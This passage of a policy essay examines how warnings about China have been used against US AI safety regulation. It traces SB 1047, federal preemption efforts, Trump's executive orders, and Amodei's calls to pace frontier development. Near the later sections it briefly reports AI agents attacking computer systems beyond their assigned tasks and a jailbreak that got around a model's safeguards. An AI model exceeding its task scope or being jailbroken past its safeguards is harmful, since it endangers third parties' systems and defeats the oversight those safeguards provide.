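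The final text also dealt with part of the problem. The shutdown requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded. If someone spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model, they became responsible for its safety. If they spent less, the original developer could still be responsible, so Meta still had some reason to worry.

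Start-ups received more attention than China. The start-up investor Y Combinator organized a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, warning that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener called this "categorically false". The claim arose from the perjury provision, which would have punished developers for lying to the state about their testing. He later removed the criminal penalty. He also stressed the $100 million threshold, which excluded nearly all start-ups.

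Andreessen Horowitz replied that some start-ups already raised more than $100 million to train models, and that the thresholds would soon catch many others. It counted at least three existing models whose original training used more than 3×10²⁵ operations, but the bill applied that figure to the computing power used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. A real burden on start-ups might have been a good reason to reject the bill, but it would have affected the race to build frontier models only if those start-ups were building them.

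A coalition letter, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, objected to the bill's whole approach because it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Astral Codex Ten answered that terrorists who fine-tune an open model to make a weapon would not comply with a Californian law on misuse, so a regulator can reach only the original developer. The two sides would have disagreed about where to place responsibility even without a foreign competitor.

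### Newsom's veto

The China argument did not persuade the legislature, which passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Californians supported the bill by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides helped write. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention China or any other foreign competitor, or argue that the bill would make the United States lose its lead. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He did worry about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and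 he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

He also rejected the main point of OpenAI's letter, writing that he disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the national-security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence.

Newsom may have had reasons that he left out of his veto message. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, describes his explanation as insincere and suggests that wealthy donors, such as the investor Ron Conway, may have influenced him. In May, Newsom had told an AI symposium that overregulation could put California "in a perilous position". Neither that account nor his remark suggests that he was thinking of China.

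If China's best chance lies in applications, Newsom's preference for rules based on how people use AI was the riskier choice for the American lead. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the law took effect in January 2026.

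## How has the argument been used to block or override state AI laws since 2025?

Newsom's veto stopped one bill, but legislators in other states were writing hundreds more. During 2025 the technology industry asked the federal government for preemption, which would block these laws in every state at once. Lobbyists and their allies in government added the "patchwork" argument to the China argument, saying that American companies would have to follow fifty sets of rules while their Chinese rivals followed one.

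### OpenAI asks for preemption

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for its forthcoming AI Action Plan (OpenAI, 2025). The submission mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count. In it, Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, listed several advantages China had over the United States, such as its power to mobilize energy and money quickly and its indifference to other countries' copyright. Another was the "regulatory arbitrage" created by American states, whose laws "are easier to enforce with domestic AI companies" than with companies based in China. He argued that Chinese developers could ignore rules that held American ones back, at a time when the American lead was "not wide" and narrowing.

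Lehane at least explained why a law might slow only one side, but his explanation applies to federal laws too. The federal government would also find it easier to enforce a safety law against a company in San Francisco than against one in Hangzhou. Any argument against state rules based on that difference is therefore also an argument against binding federal ones.

OpenAI's proposal fits this reading. The company wanted federal agencies to work with AI companies "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", giving them intelligence about foreign threats and secure places to test models. Companies that took part would be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, so state law would give way to a voluntary scheme. Seven months earlier, OpenAI was still arguing for a clear federal framework in its letter against SB 1047.

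As evidence of a burden, Lehane cited the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. His only example of the security rules he wanted Congress to override was SB 1047, which had never become law. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) predicted that the request would start the most important AI policy debate of the year.

### The Senate hearing and the ten-year moratorium

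Ted Cruz said at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing he chaired on May 8 that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and asked whether the country would keep its tradition of entrepreneurial freedom or adopt Europe's "command and control policies" (*Winning the AI Race*, 2025). He praised Congress for regulating the early internet lightly, especially for a 1998 tax moratorium that kept state laws from fragmenting online commerce. He promised a bill that would, among other things, prevent "needless state overregulation".

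Cruz took nearly all his evidence about the cost of regulation from Europe. He said that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, almost entirely because of technology and shale drilling. He did not say how much each contributed. His one example of a rule that would have helped China was a Biden-era limit on exporting chips and models, which has little in common with a state safety law.

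Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also wanted to "win against China", but she used that to argue for research funding, chip manufacturing, more electricity and technical standards. She thought standards would help American companies move faster and spread their technology abroad before another company like Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, could. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), she asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to support this work. Executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft said yes, but Sam Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

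Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, made the patchwork argument most specifically. She said that America's lead over China was shrinking to about six months while states such as California and Texas considered burdensome rules, and she asked Altman what a patchwork would do to American competitiveness. He said it would be "quite bad". He found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation, and said they would slow companies down, which was in nobody's interest. He was willing to accept "One Federal framework that is light touch". None of the other witnesses disagreed when Lummis asked whether anyone did.

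Neither of them estimated how much delay a patchwork would cause, so the six-month figure does not show how much of the lead would be lost. Altman also ranked the patchwork below other problems. When Senator Dan Sullivan asked what would keep the United States ahead, Altman began with data centers, chips and power, and said he did not think anything else could help if the country got these wrong.

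Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Abiri records that its proponents warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The moratorium would not have replaced state rules with federal safety rules, so its supporters were using the China argument to justify a decade without state rules, whether or not Congress wrote its own. A six-month lead might be a reason for some urgency, but it does not explain why states should be barred from regulating AI for ten years.

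On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans controlled the Senate, so nearly all of them voted against a measure that House Republicans had passed. A warning about China was therefore not enough to keep even Republican senators behind a ban on state laws. Not all 99 senators necessarily rejected the China argument, however, since the moratorium was a small part of a very large budget bill and some may have dropped it to get the rest through.

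### Trump's executive order

The White House kept trying to limit state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan, released that summer, discouraged state regulation, and on December 11 President Trump signed an executive order against such laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It states that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and that excessive state regulation prevents this.

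The order does not name China, but Trump did at the signing. "China is unified because they have one vote and that's President Xi," he said (NewsNation, *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws*, 2025). He also said that if companies needed 50 approvals from 50 states, "you could forget it" (Hendrix, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, 2025). The order followed months of lobbying by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*).

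Trump used this claim to justify several kinds of pressure on the states:

- He told the attorney general to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband program, the money not needed for building networks.
- He asked other agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.
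- He directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.

He also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI rules. It would spare rules on child safety and on states' own use of AI, along with most rules on data centers.

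Two of the order's three complaints about state laws have no necessary connection with China. One is that some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and the order's example is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The other is that states regulate conduct beyond their borders. Only the complaint about a patchwork of state laws concerns speed, and the order calls this a problem "particularly for start-ups", few of which compete with China at the frontier.

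Opponents questioned whether Trump could do this. OpenAI itself had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that preemption would take an act of Congress. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that Congress had by then rejected the policy twice under Republican leadership.

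### One standard or none?

The patchwork argument is partly a claim about duplicated work, which is separate from the burden of regulation itself. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that five states pass safety laws, and complying with any one of them would take a developer one week a year. If the laws have similar requirements, one safety plan and one set of tests will satisfy all five, and compliance will take little more than a week. If they conflict or require separate work, compliance could take as long as five weeks. One federal law of the same strictness would then save up to four weeks, but the developer would still need the week that complying with any such law takes.

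The patchwork argument can therefore justify replacing many rules with one of similar strength, but it does not help justify having no rule. For that, an opponent needs the original China argument, and must show that even the remaining week would do more harm in the competition with China than the law prevents.

Trump's comparison with China also supports a single standard. He admired that Chinese companies deal with one authority, and he acknowledged that it can turn them down. "Frankly, you can have disapproval too, but it's one source," he said at the signing. A national regulator with the power to refuse would be much stricter than anything in the order. It would also be stricter than SB 53, which does not require developers to get California's approval for a model.

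Supporters of preemption often measure the patchwork of state AI laws by counting bills. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said at the ceremony that more than 1,000 bills were going through state legislatures and more than 100 had passed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or fewer than one in eight. Neither count shows how many apply to developers of frontier models, the figure that matters for the lead over China.

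Some rules do conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave an example at a December 2026 panel, described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. A company cannot solve that problem by obeying the strictest rule. But Trump had promised to leave state child-protection laws alone, so the administration was willing to tolerate a patchwork in online safety even if it slowed American companies.

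In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. If those assumptions are right, preemption could help the United States at the application layer, but the estimate does not measure whether preemption would change the gap between American and Chinese models.

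By this test, OpenAI's 2025 proposal and the moratorium both went further than the patchwork argument justifies, because neither would have replaced state rules with binding federal ones. The executive order is harder to classify because Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but told his officials to start challenging state laws before one existed.

### The laws that passed

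At the signing, Trump named California, New York and Illinois as places where companies should not have to seek approval. California had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). All three states passed laws on frontier AI despite the campaign. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, less than three months after the Senate rejected the moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, little more than a week after Trump's order. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, and California passed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405.

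Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont also signed SB 5, a broad AI law, although CCIA had asked him to veto it, saying it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment".

The administration had more success in Utah, where a Republican, Doug Fiefia, had proposed a law much like California's. His HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a June primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. One primary is weak evidence of what Republican voters think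 about AI, but opposing the White House evidently did not prevent him from winning. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

Colorado also scaled back its 2024 AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements." No court had ruled by then, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed. The 2024 act was the state law most open to an objection based on China, because it could have slowed the adoption of AI. But the order's specific objection was that the act might make models give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

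### Republican opposition

Fiefia and other Republican critics of preemption mostly do not dispute that the United States is competing with China, but they argue about which level of government should act. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test different approaches while Congress does nothing. In June 2026, he was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. The lawmakers warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" to strike down state measures.

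"Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the freeze. That pace is an argument against preemption. If AI moves so fast that the country could lose its lead through a short delay, it also moves fast enough to create dangers that legislators cannot foresee, and a three-year freeze would leave the states unable to respond to them.

The critics concede that some AI risks belong to the federal government. Fiefia would leave it catastrophic risks that cross state lines and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association took a similar bipartisan position in November 2026. Under that position, Washington should oversee risks of national and international scope, and states should govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee. On that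 division, frontier laws such as SB 53 are substitutes for a federal law that does not yet exist. The states' best reply to the patchwork argument is that Congress could end the patchwork at any time by passing such a law.

### Congress in 2026

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026, again asking for a minimally burdensome national standard. EPIC described it as "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's original act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law.

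Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, tried to combine preemption with federal duties. In June they published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which contained the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft also proposed measures against catastrophic risks. Obernolte defended it by saying that it would ensure "the United States continues to lead the world in AI", as Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Industry, labor and civil society groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

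In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require them to disclose risks, submit to outside evaluation and report serious incidents, and would stop states from adding new obligations in those three areas. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. The bill fits the patchwork argument better than any other proposal since 2025, because it preempts state rules only where it sets federal ones. Obernolte again promised that the United States would remain "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

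Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that she might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. At the start of December, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules.

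A floor would give companies less uniformity than they wanted, since they would still have to check each state for stricter rules. At the December panel, Butler proposed that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them nationally, which would give companies most of that uniformity. Schruers told the same audience that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what mattered was a harmonized national approach. Butler's law would nearly provide one, but it would also impose the binding duties that OpenAI's voluntary scheme would have avoided.

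## How has the argument met the 2026 calls for federal testing and a slower frontier?

During 2025, Trump cited competition with China in opposing state AI rules. In May 2026 he raised the same objection to his own White House's plan for testing new models before release. He raised it again in September, after the head of Anthropic called for slower development and the heads of rival laboratories agreed.

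### A testing order, cut from 90 days to 30

The administration had mostly left developers alone until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their systems before others had anything similar. The White House then drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily share their most advanced models with the government before release. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that one version allowed the government up to 90 days, while some companies preferred about 14.

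According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, the draft would also have had the National Security Agency run classified evaluations and given security testers in sectors such as finance and health care access to the models. Companies already gave American and British agencies early access to some models, so the order would partly have formalized existing practice.

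Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the signing a few hours before. He told reporters that the United States was "leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". He thought the order "could've been a blocker". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, adds that he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser, and from other technology leaders.

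Trump signed a revised order on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes from the earlier text. The government's maximum access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the officials to be consulted. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the May draft "nearly identical" to the signed order. Trump's objection was sound only if a voluntary review threatened the American lead with 90 days of access but not with 30.

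That is hard to believe. The review was voluntary, and a company that took part would have kept training its next model while the finished one waited for release, so a three-month review would not have shortened the lead by three months. Late releases reduce companies' revenue and hold up businesses that want to use the models, but Anthropic was already accepting those consequences with Mythos. Trump's own description of the lead also weakens his case, since a country that is comfortably ahead can delay with less risk.

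The signed order still emphasizes speed. The White House published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and its first sentence credits American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." A later clause, quoted in CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look at new models*, rules out using the order to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. CBS News describes the 30 days as a period before release. BGR reads them as coming before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, in which case the wait for a public release could be longer.

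Days later, the Commerce Department restricted an American model far more than either version of the order would have. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former official Chris McGuire explains that the department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic had released the model on a Tuesday and took it offline that Friday. The cause was apparently a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The letter was a form of export control, so officials may have seen it as protecting the American lead. But it also made the country's most powerful model unavailable to Americans, and the May draft would not have done that to any model already on sale.

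Outsiders have had little chance to judge how the voluntary system works. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, the administration refused in August to publish its long-awaited framework on access to frontier models.

### The employees' letter

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Thezvi reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories were mainly concerned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. They wanted governments to be able to pace development. Most opponents of the 2023 letter could dismiss its signatories as outsiders or competitors, but the signatories of the July letter worked for the companies that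 would have to slow down.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, was one of the more detailed replies. Fist, Khan and colleagues were not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they thought the government should prepare for it. Under their plan, officials would first decide what level of automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers exceeded that level, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

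They also want to avoid any measure that systematically disadvantages "more cautious labs and countries", a concern close to the China argument. They still want the United States to act, and recommend extending its lead, because a longer lead gives American developers more time to manage the risks and American diplomats more to bargain with. They would also fund technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other.

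### How Amodei answers the China argument

Over the summer, AI agents at several companies attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned tasks, and in September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause made "little sense" in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if researchers use the time to make the models safer.

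He proposes three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this, because competition law may forbid such agreements. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

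Amodei accepts most of the China argument's premises. He calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger" (quoted in Falcucci, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*) and accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). His proposed response differs from that of most people who make the argument. He backs export controls, measures against distillation and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the notation used earlier, he wants to make *L* larger so that American developers have room for a larger *d*.

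On this view, the lead is worth having partly because developers can use some of it to work on safety. This answer to the China argument is coherent, but it works only if the controls slow China and American developers use the extra time to slow down. A government that believes in the race may keep the larger lead instead of using it for safety.

The column in The New Indian Express raises two further objections. Amodei's third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and he models it on the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The limit would need a method of verification that nobody has built, because satellites can count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering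 users' questions.

The other objection uses the game-theoretic model in which a leader pauses and a laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm to itself from a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not raise that expectation. By the columnist's count, Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing. The criticism is fair if the aim is to make China want to slow down, but export controls could still help with the narrower aim of keeping China from catching up, whatever its leaders want.

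Critics also attacked Amodei for accepting too much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factors such as manufacturing and alliances. Falcucci thinks Amodei's language makes his own third step harder, because China is unlikely to negotiate with people who describe it that way. Amodei has not tried to soften this impression, telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", as Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

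### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Within two days, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. On a visit to Ireland, he also said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". In the same debate, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, writing that the president's instincts about technology are often correct. The title states the China argument plainly, but the argument does not fit Amodei's proposal very well, since he wants to slow down only as far as the lead over China allows and to hinder Chinese developers in the meantime. To show that the plan was a gift, a critic would have to argue that the export controls would fail or that the slowdown would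 outlast the lead.

Neither Trump's slogan nor Bessent's remark addresses this, and neither man estimated how much of the lead Amodei's plan would use up. Trump also described a race with a finish line, whereas Prasad and Welch, who made a more careful case for speed, assumed there isn't one.

Trump did accept some safety measures. On September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. As with the June order, Trump supported checks on developers when they were voluntary and did not obviously slow anyone down.

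### Beijing's response

The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, read Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the newspaper's charge that he wanted to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and exclude China from global AI governance. Amodei does want to restrict China's chips, so the suspicion has some basis. The newspaper's article, together with Gao Wen's reply that development is "paramount", supports the premise that China would not slow down just because Americans did. It offers much less evidence about whether China would accept a deal on better terms.

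Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. That threat works only if the United States is willing to hold back once China agrees. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep export controls in place while the two countries negotiate, which gives China less reason to sign.

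The two governments agreed to talk. Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit in late September, and on September 25 the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement a day later used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Writing at the end of November, Amodei praised the White House for setting up the hotline and encouraging further cooperation, but mentioned no agreement on the pace of development. A hotline may help contain an accident, but it doesn't slow developers in either country. The talks show that China will discuss the dangers with the United States, but they are weak evidence against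 the claim that it would refuse to slow down.

### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In the second part of his essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and make developers meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that the government could block models it considered unsafe, and that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

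That waiting period is about as long as the review in Trump's May draft, but the China argument is stronger against it because it would be compulsory and would delay the development of the next model instead of the release of the current one. If AI is doing much of the research, a delay in development is what would reduce the lead. Amodei also reported that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so one leading developer has accepted a slowdown of roughly this kind without waiting for its rivals or for China.

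He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to thezvi's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he answers the China argument by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He endorsed three bills to restrain China. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, replied that slowing down was not enough, and promoted a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. If such a ban applied only to American developers, the China argument would count against it as much as against an indefinite pause.

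Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei claims, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, China is his real objection to a pause. Thezvi presumes he would not, because Amodei also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and both reasons would remain if China agreed to stop.

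## Who gains from the argument, and do they act on it consistently?

Most of the companies and investors who make the China argument could lose money under the measures they oppose. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) notes that federal safety requirements could reduce profits by slowing the release of new models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing stock offerings expected to be among the largest ever. This financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check whether they still accept the argument when doing so would cost them money.

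### Antitrust, privacy and copyright

Technology companies cited China against other kinds of regulation before they cited it against AI safety laws. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, traces this history through antitrust and privacy law. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" as a response to proposals to divide Facebook. In 2021 CCIA, the trade group that later campaigned for preemption, published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills would endanger national security. Former senior defense officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations linked to or funded by large technology companies. A year later, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made the same objection to a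 federal privacy bill.

AI Now points out that the antitrust version of the argument was awkward because Beijing was taking tougher antitrust action against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, at about the same time.

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House used the China argument more widely. Transformer found that it mentioned China in every policy proposal, including faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. That month Altman said the United States could strengthen its lead over China by making it easier to train models on copyrighted material, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Pushes for More AI ‘Freedom,’ Less Regulation*. This is plausible, because a developer that has to license its data or do without it may fall behind one that uses whatever it likes. But the change would also save OpenAI money at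 the expense of writers and film-makers.

If losing to China would be a catastrophe, that could justify almost any favor to the industry. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could provide a "backstop" for data center financing. She quickly retracted this, and Altman said the company did not want government guarantees. Transformer's *A federal AI backstop is not as insane as it sounds* quotes the Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal, who asked what case against bailouts would remain if winning the race were a matter of survival. He wasn't recommending bailouts, but it is hard to answer his question without admitting that some things matter more than the lead over China.

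Defense contractors gain from the race through defense contracts. Palantir and Scale AI both warned about China while urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million.

### Advertising and campaign money

Meta funds an advocacy group called the American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. Transformer quotes the group's chief executive as saying that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". He later accused lawmakers who wanted more regulation, such as Bernie Sanders, of falling for a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centers.

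Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can accept unlimited donations), is better documented. When it launched in August 2025, it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, used federal filings to put its funding at $125 million and named the donors as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders. Reuters counts $25 million from the Brockmans and $50 million from the firm and its founders, a total of $75 million, so the published figures do not fully agree.

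By early November 2026 Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million. It gave $20 million each to a committee that appeals to Democratic voters and one that appeals to Republicans. Many of the committees' advertisements do not mention AI. One that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, referred only to his support for technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Voters could not tell from it that the donors wanted lighter regulation of AI.

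The network spent more on the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat than on any other race. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

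Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which *WIRED* reported on May 1, 2026 was paying social media influencers. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the story, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, they were to promote American AI and discuss how Chinese progress could endanger American jobs, data privacy and national security. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, complained in a press release that the posts did not disclose who was paying (*OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad*, 2026). The campaign evidently tried to make people afraid of Chinese AI. That fear alone doesn't favor weaker rules for American developers, and it could just as easily lead voters to demand restrictions on Chinese apps or a ban on chip sales.

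Some influencers instead promoted selling Nvidia's chips to China. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced shortened links on X to a marketing firm called Urban Legend and identified more than 80 influencers whom the firm had probably paid to share articles on AI. Some of the articles defended the chip sales. One post listed Build American AI as its sponsor, and other campaigns were connected to a group linked to David Sacks. The links do not show who paid for the posts about chips, and Urban Legend, which has many clients, declined to comment. Model Republic is a critic of the industry.

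### Chip sales as a test of consistency

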